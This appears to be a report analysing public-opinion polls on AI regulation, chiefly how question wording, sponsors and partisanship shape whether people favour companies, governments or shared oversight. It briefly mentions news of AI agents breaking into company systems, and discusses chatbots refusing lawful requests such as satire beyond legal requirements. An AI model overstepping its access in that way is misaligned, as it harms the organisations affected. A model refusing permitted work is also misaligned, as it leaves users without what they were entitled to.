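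### American opinion in 2026

Most of the recent polling comes from the US, where federal rules are still mostly proposals. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked largely the same people the same question twice in 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In February and March, 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. By June and July, 68% thought it had done too little, including 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans. The overall increase could be due to chance.

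Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% thought the government had done too little, according to the spring survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Among those who expected a very negative effect, the share was 83%. The center also asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The federal government was chosen by 52% and the states by 15%, while a third of people weren't sure.

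Some of Annenberg's other questions relate more closely to AI output. Half of Americans (51%) expected AI to harm the accuracy of news and information online, and 61% expected it to harm children's safety online. These worries help explain the demand for action, but someone could answer "too little" whether they want companies to keep writing the rules under a stricter inspector or want Congress to write them.

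The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked them to choose between two options. Under one, AI companies would "develop and follow their own safety standards" and judge for themselves whether they met them. Under the other, the federal government would set standards for the most advanced models and check whether companies met them. Of those surveyed, 62% chose the government option, 24% chose the company option, and 14% were unsure. The margin of error was 4.2 points, and the full wording is in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

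Democrats chose government-led standards by 67% to 23% and Republicans by 61% to 25%. In the same poll, 94% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was doing his job, yet most were willing to let his administration set and check safety standards. This is some evidence that people can support government rules even when the other party is in power, though only a poll under a Democratic president could show whether Republicans would do the same.

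In the same survey, voters preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They preferred a formal safety review before release to light-touch oversight, in which the government mostly waits for problems, by 68% to 20%. They also preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which summarizes these results, reports that support for oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight wordings. The institute's earlier poll of closely contested seats, *New Polling*, found that 81% favored guardrails in states with competitive Senate races.

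These large majorities apply to a narrower question than the headlines suggest. Before choosing between companies and government, people had read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks in several earlier questions. The options concerned the most advanced models and their security risks, so the results are weak evidence of who people think should decide whether a chatbot may write satire. The company option also combined writing the standards with checking them. A voter who was happy for companies to write standards but wanted somebody else to check them would probably have chosen the government.

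Government led companies by 38 points in the institute's poll, but by only about 2.8 points among Americans in the conjoint experiment. The experiment treated the purpose of the rule as a separate feature, so respondents could choose a safe AI policy made by companies. In the poll, the company option included an obvious weakness. The poll shows that Americans strongly dislike companies judging their own conduct. The experiment suggests that they care much less about who writes the rules once they are promised that the rules will put safety first.

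### The mood in the autumn

Demand for government action grew during 2026. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation was 62% among frequent AI users and 61% among Republicans. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but Rasmussen Reports, which has a conservative reputation, found similar support in September. Nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.

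A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October found that 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation, 商傳媒 reported. In the same poll, 57% of voters thought the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Many people who want government rules are therefore disappointed with their current government. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). These voters may want to keep the party in power from controlling AI regulation.

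Events probably influenced these answers. By October, voters had read about AI agents breaking into company systems and researchers warning of human extinction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which eight in 10 adults thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, where public views on regulation have shifted sharply after accidents. If that comparison holds, support for state authority could rise further after serious AI incidents, or fall again if a year passes without them.

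Support for more AI regulation is also broader than agreement on who should regulate. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach to developing AI but agreed little on who should regulate it. In a Gallup poll that allowed more than one answer, 54% wanted the US government to create rules for AI companies, 53% wanted companies to create a shared set of rules together, and only 16% would let each company write its own. When Navigator asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts from outside government and industry, 33% included a new federal agency, and 21% included AI companies.

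## The case for shared or independent authority

Someone who doesn't want AI companies to judge their own conduct may not want ministers to judge it either. Companies and governments could share responsibility, so that each checks the other, or a body independent of both could take over part of the work. Pollsters have found a lot of support for sharing responsibility, but what people think this would involve is much less clear.

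### How companies and governments could check each other

Under shared authority, companies and governments can each supply what the other lacks. Companies have the logs that regulators need to tell whether a filter works, and governments can make a careless company install one, which its competitors can't do.

Sharing authority can also make it harder to abuse. Suppose a ministry wants a video generator to stop making clips of the minister, including obvious satire. A ministry that controlled the filters could block the clips without telling anyone, but if the company controls them, officials have to take their demand to someone who can refuse, publish it or go to court. The company might also abuse its control, for example by quietly weakening its filter against fake confessions because the clips attract subscribers. If inspectors can test the generator without warning, the company has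 to expect them to notice.

These checks work only while the two sides want different things. Jacob Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, gives an example from India in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article for the American free-speech group FIRE. The Indian government accused Google of breaking the law after its chatbot Gemini said that people had accused Prime Minister Narendra Modi of policies that some experts call fascist. Google then limited what Gemini could say about Modi for much of 2024. Google could have resisted, but it had a very large market in India to protect.

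Mchangama fears that public support for strict limits could lead to "government-mandated corporate control" of what people can find out. Under such a system, a user whose request is refused can't tell whether the company or the government made the rule, so neither has to defend it. Sharing authority is safer if officials make their demands in public, companies can challenge them, and users learn when a refusal follows from a law.

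Dividing the work doesn't guarantee any of this. In both the EU and China, the state writes rules and companies apply them, but a company in the EU can challenge a fine in court, while a company in China has little chance of refusing to comply.

Americans would have to divide the work differently. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) explain that US courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that restrict protected speech because of its content. Under this test, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible. A company can ban jokes about ministers, but the ban would probably fail that test if a federal agency helped to write it. The government's share would therefore mostly cover speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as fraud, defamation and child sexual abuse material.

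### A body that answers to neither side

An independent body would take some enforcement jobs away from everyone with an interest in the result. For example, a panel of experts could test whether a video generator refuses to make fake confessions and publish what it finds. It could hear complaints from people shown in fake videos and from satirists whose harmless requests the generator refused. Its members would serve fixed terms, so neither a minister nor a company could dismiss them for an embarrassing report. For the same reason, most democracies don't let candidates count the votes.

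Independence could also help a rule outlast an election, since voters on both sides might accept a panel that both main parties helped choose.

The first practical difficulty is how to fund inspectors. If companies choose and pay their own, the inspectors have a reason to keep their clients happy. The outside safety auditors that the White House wants leading AI developers to hire could have this problem. If the money comes from the government's yearly budget, ministers can cut it. Charging every company a fee fixed in advance by law would reduce both risks.

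Enforcement powers are harder to arrange because a body that can enter a company's offices or impose a fine needs a law to authorize it, and a later legislature can repeal that law. In the US, a body with such powers would count as part of the state, so the First Amendment would limit it just as it limits Congress. A private body would avoid this limit, but it could only give advice or rely on companies' consent.

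Voters can remove a legislator but not an independent panel. The panel's supporters can answer that legislators should still write the rules and the panel should only check compliance. Testers can judge whether a filter blocks nine fake confessions in ten, but expertise in AI doesn't give anyone a special right to decide political questions, such as whether satire of a minister should be legal.

Some proposals would put this authority above individual countries. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes plans for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would keep a register of approved operators of the most advanced models, inspect the places where developers train them and demand reports while the models run. Supporters argue that a single country's rules may achieve little if developers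 can move somewhere less strict and governments weaken their rules to attract them.

This argument is much stronger for dangerous capabilities than for most output rules. Governments may agree that no AI system should help someone build a nuclear weapon, but they disagree deeply about whether one may mock leaders or religion. American support for international enforcement also mainly concerns security. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74% wanted the US to work for a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency monitoring and enforcing it.

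There is some direct evidence that Americans want an independent body. Gallup found that majorities favored having independent experts test AI systems. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that Americans of both parties overwhelmingly wanted guardrails but had little confidence in either government or industry to provide them. An independent body could fill that gap, though Fathom has an interest in this conclusion because its stated mission is to build a new system of AI governance.

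### What people in 33 countries chose

The widest evidence on shared authority comes from a survey that YouGov, a polling company, and its partners carried out in 33 countries in October 2024, using questions designed by The Future of Free Speech (2025). Latham, a journalist who covered the results, reported more than 52,000 respondents, or about 1,600 per country. The countries ranged from Norway and Japan to Nigeria, Turkey and Venezuela, but didn't include China. Skaaning and Krishnarajan (2025), in *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?*, used the answers mainly to compare support for free speech, but the survey also included new questions on the use and regulation of generative AI.

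In every country surveyed except Taiwan, the largest share of respondents, though not necessarily a majority, wanted governments and technology companies to regulate generative AI together, according to FIRE. Compared with generative AI, larger shares wanted social media to be unregulated or regulated by companies alone.

In the Reuters Institute's survey, which ran in eight countries in the same month, respondents could not choose both companies and governments, and overall they leaned towards companies on generative AI. The larger survey included all eight countries, and the shared option came first in each. This suggests that many people who lean one way when they have to choose would prefer the shared option if they had it.

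Reason's *Survey*, an article about the results, put American support for government regulation of AI-generated speech at 53%. That figure probably combines people who wanted the government to act alone with people who wanted it to act alongside companies. If so, well over a third of Americans wanted no government role, even though shared enforcement was the most popular answer.

The Future of Free Speech, which paid for the survey, campaigns for free expression, and its staff dislike much of what respondents chose. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues want any regulation to stay focused on "real, direct, and imminent harms". The results are therefore less suspicious than if they had matched the group's views. However, the survey also asked about AI content that insults religions or the national flag, and about deepfakes of politicians, which most people disliked. If respondents saw those questions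 first, they may have had the worst uses of AI in mind when they decided who should regulate it.

### Social media three years earlier

In an earlier study, *Who Cares about Free Speech?* (2021), the same two researchers, Skaaning and Krishnarajan, asked who, if anyone, should be responsible for regulating content on platforms such as Facebook and Twitter. YouGov and its partners surveyed between 950 and 1,778 people in each of 33 countries in February 2021. The table shows some of the answers. Its last row is an average in which every country counts equally.

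| | No regulation | Companies | Government | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 12% | 26% | 10% | 52% |
| UK | 7% | 39% | 5% | 49% |
| Taiwan | 15% | 24% | 21% | 41% |
| Germany | 21% | 44% | 4% | 31% |
| US | 29% | 37% | 4% | 30% |
| Poland | 30% | 57% | 3% | 10% |
| 33-country average | 20% | 42% | 7% | 31% |

"Both" came first in only ten countries, and companies alone in the other 23. Very few people anywhere wanted the government to act alone. Support for that was highest in Taiwan, which later became the only country where shared regulation of AI wasn't the most popular choice.

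The change is most striking in Poland and the Czech Republic, where only 10% chose "both" for social media. The researchers link this to memories of Communist rule, when the state tightly controlled public debate. By 2024, "both" was the leading answer on AI in these countries too. If the survey again offered four answers, more than 25% must have chosen "both", at least two and a half times the share for social media. The three years between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but the 2024 survey also found more support for shared authority over AI than over social media.

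Facebook helped fund the 2021 report, and the finding that people want social media companies to regulate themselves suits Facebook, though Justitia, the Danish think tank that published the report, took sole responsibility for it. The answers also depended on what people were told before the question. The researchers told one group that fake news was said to be widespread on social media, and another that platforms were said to repress free speech widely. Support for regulation was lower in the free-speech group in every country, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

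### What Americans would trust to run advanced AI

In March and April 2025, Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND and weighted the answers to match the population. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or higher, and 48% gave it a ten. Respondents were then asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. They chose one answer from a randomly ordered list that included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

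Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. The most common single answer overall, though, was "none of the above". The researchers treat this as giving no opinion, but it could equally mean that people trusted nobody on the list. Some may have wanted an independent body, which the list didn't include even though the earlier question had mentioned a non-profit organisation as a possible overseer. Others may not have been paying attention. In an older American survey about AI, the research group GovAI linked similar non-responses to inattention, which it judged by how long people took to finish.

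The two partnerships also appealed to different people, and adding them together hides that the people keenest on oversight were drawn only to the multinational one. The researchers estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of choosing an arrangement rather than "none of the above", holding the others constant. Their estimates imply that the odds of choosing the multinational partnership were about 2.3 times as high for someone who rated monitoring at ten as for someone who rated it at six. The rating made no detectable difference to the odds of choosing the public-private partnership. Men's odds of choosing that partnership were about 2.6 times women's, and the odds for people in households earning $100,000 or more were nearly three times those for people in households earning under $25,000.

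The phrase "manage and operate" causes a bigger problem. The researchers chose it because they thought the public would find it easier than abstract questions about governance, and because some policy proposals would limit who may run advanced models. But running an airline is a different job from inspecting one, and a passenger may want different people to do each. A government that helps operate an AI system is no longer an outsider when the system breaks a rule. Someone who wants a partnership to run advanced AI might want a court, or another body outside the partnership, to police it.

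### Is "both" a real preference?

People may choose "both" because they have thought about how to divide the work, or because it sounds moderate and spares them a decision. In the 2021 survey, the four answers add up to about 100% in every country, so the results don't show how many people were undecided, and some undecided people must have ticked "both".

The other answers in that survey are evidence against the idea that most people chose "both" out of laziness. Malaysians chose it five times as often as Poles, though it was equally easy to tick in both countries. It was also more popular for AI than for social media, which we wouldn't expect if people chose it mainly because they were undecided. That difference could be because people know less about AI, so more of them were undecided. But RAND's results are evidence against this explanation, because people without an opinion could choose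 "none of the above", and partnerships still received more than half of the remaining answers.

Other surveys are consistent with people deliberately wanting companies and government to play different roles. The people AlgoSoc surveyed wanted developers to design AI safely and the government to judge when it is safe, and the same person can sensibly want both. In the Gallup poll that allowed several answers, 54% wanted government rules and 53% wanted companies to write a shared set of rules. Those figures add up to 107%, so between 7% and 53% of people chose both.

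In a December 2024 poll that Axios (2024) reported, 62% of Americans liked the idea of AI companies and the government working together to advance responsible AI development, and 60% wanted companies to help the government test the AI tools that federal workers use. This support for cooperation may not extend to mutual checking, such as inspections that embarrass companies or lawsuits by companies against the government.

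Even people who choose "both" after careful thought haven't said who should prevail when the two sides disagree. In a hypothetical example, a company and a regulator review the same 100 borderline requests. The company would refuse 30 and the regulator 20, including 10 that both would refuse. Users would face 40 refusals (30 + 20 − 10) if either side could block a request, but only 10 if both had to agree to block it.

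Someone worried about sexual deepfakes might choose "both" so that one authority can block what the other misses, and would prefer the system with 40 refusals. Someone worried about censorship might choose it so that nothing is restricted unless both authorities agree, and would prefer the system with 10. Most existing arrangements resemble the stricter system, because the law requires some refusals and companies may add any others they like. Shared regulation would therefore disappoint many of the people who chose it to protect speech.

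A court or an independent panel could settle the disagreements instead, which would combine the two arrangements. Courts already settle some of them when a company challenges a law. But when a chatbot refuses a lawful request, the user usually has nowhere to appeal. A panel would need the power to overrule companies as well as governments.

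## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The same public can appear to want companies in charge, governments in charge, or both, depending on which answers a pollster offers. Real polls differ in several ways at once, so the effect is easiest to see in an invented population.

### A hundred invented people

Suppose that out of 100 people, 25 want companies alone to set limits on AI, 20 want the government alone, 45 want both and 10 want neither. Nobody changes their mind between the questions that follow.

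One pollster offers two options, companies or government. The 10 people who want neither skip the question. The 45 who want both have to pick one, and small cues can change which one they pick. If the question mentions engineers and 30 of those 45 pick companies, companies win by 55 to 35. If it mentions accidents instead and 35 of them pick the government, the government wins by 55 to 35.

A second pollster adds "both" and "neither" as options and gets the true figures, with 45% choosing "both", 25% only companies and 20% only government. "Both" leads but falls short of a majority. A third asks about companies and government separately and finds a majority for each, 70% for companies (25 + 45) and 65% for government (20 + 45).

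| Question (invented results) | Companies | Government | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, mentions engineers | 55 | 35 | 10 skip |
| Two options, mentions accidents | 35 | 55 | 10 skip |
| Four options | 25 | 20 | 45 both, 10 neither |
| Should each have a role? (yes) | 70 | 65 | |

A campaigner could ask a fifth question, whether companies should enforce the rules without the government. Only 25 people would agree, and the campaigner could announce that the public rejects self-regulation by three to one.

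As with the Gallup poll that allowed several answers, the totals show a minimum overlap. The 70 and 65 add up to 135, so at least 35 people must have said yes twice. (The true number is 45.)

### Rating each actor, or choosing one

In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters how much responsibility the tech industry, the federal government and state governments should each have for regulating AI. The share answering "a great deal" was 54% for the tech industry, 51% for the federal government and 39% for state governments. The shares answering either "a great deal" or "some" were 85%, 85% and 81%.

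At least 70% of voters (85 + 85 − 100) gave some responsibility to both the industry and the federal government. That is a large majority for sharing responsibility, although "some" is an easy standard to meet. Between 5% and 51% of voters could have answered "a great deal" for both, so Fox's totals don't show whether the strongest supporters of each are the same people or two opposing camps. Fox News wrote that slightly more voters wanted responsibility to fall to the tech side, which makes the question sound like a choice between actors, but voters could give every actor the highest rating.

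Five months earlier, the same two polling firms had asked 1,001 registered voters to choose whom they trusted most to regulate AI (Fox News, 2025). The tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), while 11% thought AI should not be regulated.

By May, Fox had replaced a single choice with separate ratings and was asking who should have responsibility instead of whom voters trust. A voter who trusts Congress most can still want the industry to have a great deal of responsibility, so the near doubling of the industry's figure doesn't show that support for it grew.

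The industry finished first in the December result partly because the vote for government was split among three options, which together drew 61%. Those respondents wouldn't necessarily all choose government in a two-way question, since someone who picked the states might trust the industry more than Congress.

When Fox asked voters in June 2026 whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat, 52% chose Big Tech and 47% chose big government (Fox News, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 2026). A month earlier, voters had given the tech industry at least as much responsibility as the federal government. The two results are consistent if many voters think of responsibility as a duty to behave well rather than a right to decide.

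### Who decides and who is to blame

A Canadian survey shows how much that distinction matters. *Canadians’ Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,454 people, conducted in late November and early December 2025, about harm that AI chatbots cause to young people. It found that 56% held AI companies primarily responsible, compared with 12% for parents, 9% for young people themselves and 8% for the government.

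Most of the Canadians surveyed blamed companies and wanted someone else to constrain them. On its own, the 56% to 8% result on the blame question could be mistaken for a strong preference for company control. But 69% of the same respondents wanted stricter rules on how chatbots interact with young people, 6% wanted looser ones, and 60% supported independent oversight. The researchers treat the 56% as an "unambiguous democratic mandate" for binding obligations on companies. The blame question alone isn't enough to justify that conclusion, but the answers on rules lend it some support.

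Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) also concerns blame, but uses a ranking. In March 2026, the polling company asked 1,000 American adults to rank four options by how much responsibility each bears for harmful political content generated by AI. The platform where the content was posted came first for only 12% of respondents, second for 32%, third for 34% and last for 21%.

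If people had ranked the four candidates at random, each would have come first 25% of the time, so platforms did attract less blame than average. But the title overstates the result, because someone who ranks the platform third may still think it bears plenty of responsibility, and the format didn't let anyone blame two candidates equally. The platform also might not be the company that made the AI. If someone makes a fake confession with one company's video generator and posts it on another company's network, this question covers only the network.

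### Two headlines and the questions behind them

The best-known American result in favor of companies comes from an Ipsos poll, which *How do Americans feel about generative AI?* (Jackson, Feldman and Mendez, 2023) summed up as "Americans want businesses to regulate AI". In April 2023, Ipsos asked 1,008 adults which of two statements was closer to their opinion. One said the individual company developing the AI has the responsibility "to ensure it is accurate and not harmful", and the other said the government has the responsibility to "set rules and limit risks of AI". The company statement got 53%, the government statement got 44%, and 4% skipped the question.

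The two statements describe different jobs, and one person could easily agree with both. The 53% chose a company's duty to make a safe product over the government's duty to regulate. Ipsos didn't offer the option of companies writing their own rules, so the 53% didn't choose that.

Other answers in the same poll weaken the case that respondents wanted companies to regulate themselves. Three-quarters had little or no trust in AI companies to develop the technology carefully and with the public's well-being in mind. Three-quarters also saw unchecked development, leading to disinformation and economic chaos, as a greater threat than government intervention that slows American technology down. Chris Jackson of Ipsos told Marketing Dive (2023) that the public's view seemed contradictory. Much of the contradiction disappears if respondents were giving companies a duty they doubted companies would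 fulfil.

Eight weeks after its April poll, Ipsos asked the same online panel who was most responsible for several separate tasks, and this time let people say they were unsure (*Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly*, 2023). Companies led the government by 38% to 14% on making sure that AI gives accurate results. The two were almost level on preventing the spread of AI misinformation, with 28% choosing the government and 26% choosing companies. The government led by 31% to 24% on protecting creators from unfair use of their work. The company statement in the April poll had mentioned accuracy, the only one of these three tasks on which companies had a clear lead, and this may have helped it win.

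A YouGov poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023 produced the opposite headline. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo by an American consumer advocacy group, presents it as a 6–1 rejection of self-regulation by the tech industry. That ratio seems to come from a question about trust. According to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*, 82% distrusted tech executives and 13% trusted them, a ratio of just over six to one.

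People can distrust AI executives without wanting the government to enforce the rules. Ipsos found in June that 83% of Americans didn't trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly, and 72% didn't trust the federal government to regulate it. By the memo's reasoning, the second result would mean that Americans had also rejected federal regulation.

YouGov also asked these voters a separate question about government, and 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, 14% opposed one and 30% were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Since 82% distrusted tech executives, at least 26% must have distrusted them without supporting an agency. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that voters preferred federal regulation to self-regulation and cited the 82% as evidence. It should have cited the 56%, which is still a majority.

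In a later survey, the AI Policy Institute, which sponsored the poll, asked people whether they agreed that tech executives "can’t be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", and 73% agreed while 14% disagreed. The question included only the case against executives, which invites agreement.

These are the main questions side by side:

| Poll | Date | What people judged | Answers on offer | Result |
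|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues (Ipsos) | Apr 2023 | Which statement is closer to their view | Company ensures its AI is accurate and harmless; government sets rules and limits risks | 53% company, 44% government |
| Ipsos | Jun 2023 | Who is most responsible for preventing the spread of AI misinformation | Government; companies; consumers; unsure | 28% government, 26% companies, 14% consumers |
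| YouGov for AIPI | Jul 2023 | Whether they trust tech executives to regulate AI | Trust or distrust | 82% distrust, 13% trust |
| YouGov, same poll | Jul 2023 | A federal agency to regulate AI | Support; oppose; unsure | 56% support, 14% oppose, 30% unsure |
| Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy | Nov–Dec 2025 | Who is primarily responsible when chatbots harm young people | One choice, including AI companies, parents, young people and government | 56% companies, 8% government |
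| Fox News | Dec 2025 | Whom they trust most to regulate AI | One of tech industry, states, Congress, president; or no regulation | 28% industry, 26% states, 24% Congress, 11% president, 11% no regulation |
| Verasight | Mar 2026 | Blame for harmful political content made by AI | Four candidates in order | 12% put the platform first |
| Fox News | May 2026 | How much responsibility each actor should have | Great deal, some, not much or none, for each | "Great deal": 54% industry, 51% federal government, 39% states |

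### Unsure answers, order and awareness

Pollsters' methods affect how much uncertainty shows up in their results. About a third of respondents were unsure on several of Ipsos's June questions, and 30% of YouGov's voters were unsure about a federal agency. On Fox's December question, 1% of respondents answered "don't know". Fox prints that answer in brackets, which usually means interviewers record it only when someone volunteers it. In May, Fox also told interviewers to press anyone who answered "both" on some questions with "Well, if you had to pick". One of these questions was whether the US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone. The result was 51% to 49%, with almost nobody undecided.

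When a poll offers an "unsure" option, support can look weaker or stronger depending on whether unsure voters are counted. Support for the federal agency was 56% among all voters, but 80% among those who took a side (56 ÷ 70). Both figures are accurate, but applying the second to all voters assumes that the unsure voters would have split the same way if pressed, and nobody knows whether they would.

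The order of the answer options also affects responses, as it did in the seven-country conjoint experiment. Fox reduces this effect by shuffling its options, though in December it always listed the option of no regulation last.

Shuffling the answers doesn't remove the influence of earlier questions. Just before the May ratings, Fox asked how urgent it was for the government to address AI regulation, and 78% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent. That question may have raised the federal government's rating by leading voters to think of regulation as the government's job, but we can't tell by how much without a second group that skipped it.

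Cues in a question probably influence people most when they know little about the subject. When Ipsos ran its two-statement question in April 2023, only 16% of Americans had used generative AI. That summer, 33% had heard a lot about AI, 56% a little and 10% nothing, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023). In Fox's December 2025 poll, 35% of voters used AI at least weekly and 27% never did. Fox surveyed voters and Ipsos surveyed all adults, but the gap in experience is large enough that the 2023 results are poor evidence of what Americans want now.

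Two Ipsos polls from 2023 suggest that wording can strongly affect how much people say they trust AI companies. In June, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to develop their systems responsibly. Five weeks later, Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) reported that 48% agreed that they trusted tech companies to uphold their commitment to developing AI responsibly. News of the commitments may have reassured some people, but trust in an industry rarely triples in five weeks. Most of the increase probably came from the July question, which asked people to agree with a positive statement about companies that had just made a promise. In the same poll, 71% wanted Congress to turn the promises into law.

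### Who pays for the question

In November 2025, American politicians were debating whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. TechNet (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, reported that 75% of voters wanted a single national policy on AI development, and that 68% believed state and local authorities might lack the knowledge to identify security weaknesses and should not set security standards. That same month, a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, cited in Public Citizen's memo, found that 57% opposed and 19% supported using military spending legislation to block state AI rules.

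Both results can be accurate, because each sponsor described the side of the proposal that helped its case. "A single national policy" sounds orderly, while slipping a ban on state laws into a military spending bill sounds underhand. TechNet's second question also combined two claims, so a voter who thinks that states lack expertise but should set standards anyway had no way to answer it.

Sponsors rarely need to tamper with data, because they choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. AIPI announced in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* that its core mission was "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI. An organisation with that mission has little reason to ask what people fear about regulators. Demand Progress, a campaign group with the same interest, reported in *National AI Toplines* (2025) that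 70% of likely voters distrusted AI companies to adequately prioritise safety and 12% trusted them.

Funding also deserves attention when the sponsor isn't a campaigner. The Canadian researchers, who recommended stronger regulation, receive part of their funding from a government programme. Ipsos wrote its report on the April 2023 poll for business leaders, and its headline results included the finding that Americans wanted businesses to regulate AI.

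The sponsored figures still have some value, because polls for news organisations also find large majorities for government action. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 68% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). But that question covered only the government, so many of the 68% may want companies to have a role as well.

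### Which comparisons are valid

The safest comparisons are between answers that the same people gave on the same scale. Fox's May ratings indicate that voters wanted the tech industry and the federal government to have roughly equal responsibility, and the states somewhat less. Ipsos's June questions indicate that Americans gave companies a bigger role in ensuring accuracy than in stopping misinformation.

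Comparing groups is also reasonable if they answered the same question, as Democrats and Republicans do within one poll. Comparing countries is a little riskier, because translation can change a question and people in some countries may answer less freely. Measuring a trend requires the same wording, the same kind of sample and a similar place in the questionnaire each time. Annenberg's repeated question about whether the government had done too little to regulate AI meets these conditions. Fox's two questions about who should regulate AI do not, so we can't conclude from them that the industry gained support between December and May.

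These polls asked different questions, so comparing their results doesn't show whether opinion changed. Ipsos's 53% for companies in April 2023 and the 82% distrust of tech executives that July don't show that Americans turned against self-regulation in three months. The Reuters Institute found 38% of Americans favoring company responsibility in October 2024, but this doesn't show a fall from 53%, because its question was about policies on content and offered "don't know". The similarity between Ipsos's 53% and Fox's 54% for the tech industry in 2026 is equally meaningless, because Fox's voters could choose the government too.

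Even when polls use different formats, researchers can check whether one set of opinions could produce all the results, as it could for the Reuters Institute's question and the 33-country survey. To measure the effect of wording alone, a pollster would have to randomly split one sample and ask each half a different version of the question.

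## Whether trust explains who people choose

Most Americans want their government to regulate AI, even though most doubt it can do so well. Two views of how people choose an enforcer explain this differently.

One view is that people choose the institution they trust more, or distrust less. A Brazilian with little faith in officials would lean toward companies, and an American whose party loses the White House would lose interest in federal enforcement until that party wins again. Another view is that people want rules even from institutions they distrust, much as people report burglaries even when they doubt the police will catch the burglar. Support for state enforcement should rise and fall with elections if the first view is right, but depend much less on them if the second is.

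### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that the median share with at least some trust in their own country was 55%, while the median share with little or none was 32%. The table shows the share with at least some trust in each regulator for a few of the countries in Pew Research Center (2025).

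| | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| US | 44% | 43% | – | 13% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| 25-country median | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

Nigerians trusted all three foreign regulators far more than their own country, and Greeks did too, by smaller margins. Someone who stops trusting their own state may therefore want an international regulator instead of company rules.

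Whether the left or the right was more trusting depended on which regulator Pew asked about. In 15 countries, people on the right trusted the US to regulate AI more than people on the left did, by 53% to 15% in Australia and 45% to 21% in Spain, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. Turkey was the exception, with 30% on the left and 16% on the right. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted the EU, compared with 61% on the right. Donald Trump had recently returned to office, so people may simply have trusted governments closer to their own politics, including foreign ones. Pew's figures don't show whether the left trusted the US more under Joe Biden.

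People's trust in a regulator also depended heavily on their general opinion of it. Among Poles with a favorable view of the EU, 61% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavorable view. Probably few of them based their answers on the EU's record with AI.

In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party trusted their country to regulate AI more than nonsupporters did. But Pew counted people who named no party as nonsupporters. These people may distrust politics whoever governs, so some of the gap could remain after any election.

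The wording also affects the level of trust. Pew asked about people's "country", and 44% of Americans expressed trust. Dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* reports a figure of only 31% for the US from a different survey, cited in Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026. That survey asked about trust in national governments to regulate AI responsibly, and the US figure was the lowest of any country it covered.

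### How the American parties traded places

Comparing answers before and after a change of president is a better test than comparing groups at one moment. Pew asked Americans about their confidence in AI regulation in 2024, under Biden, and again in February 2026, under Trump, in a survey of 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the shares with "not too much" confidence or none, counting independents with the party they lean toward.

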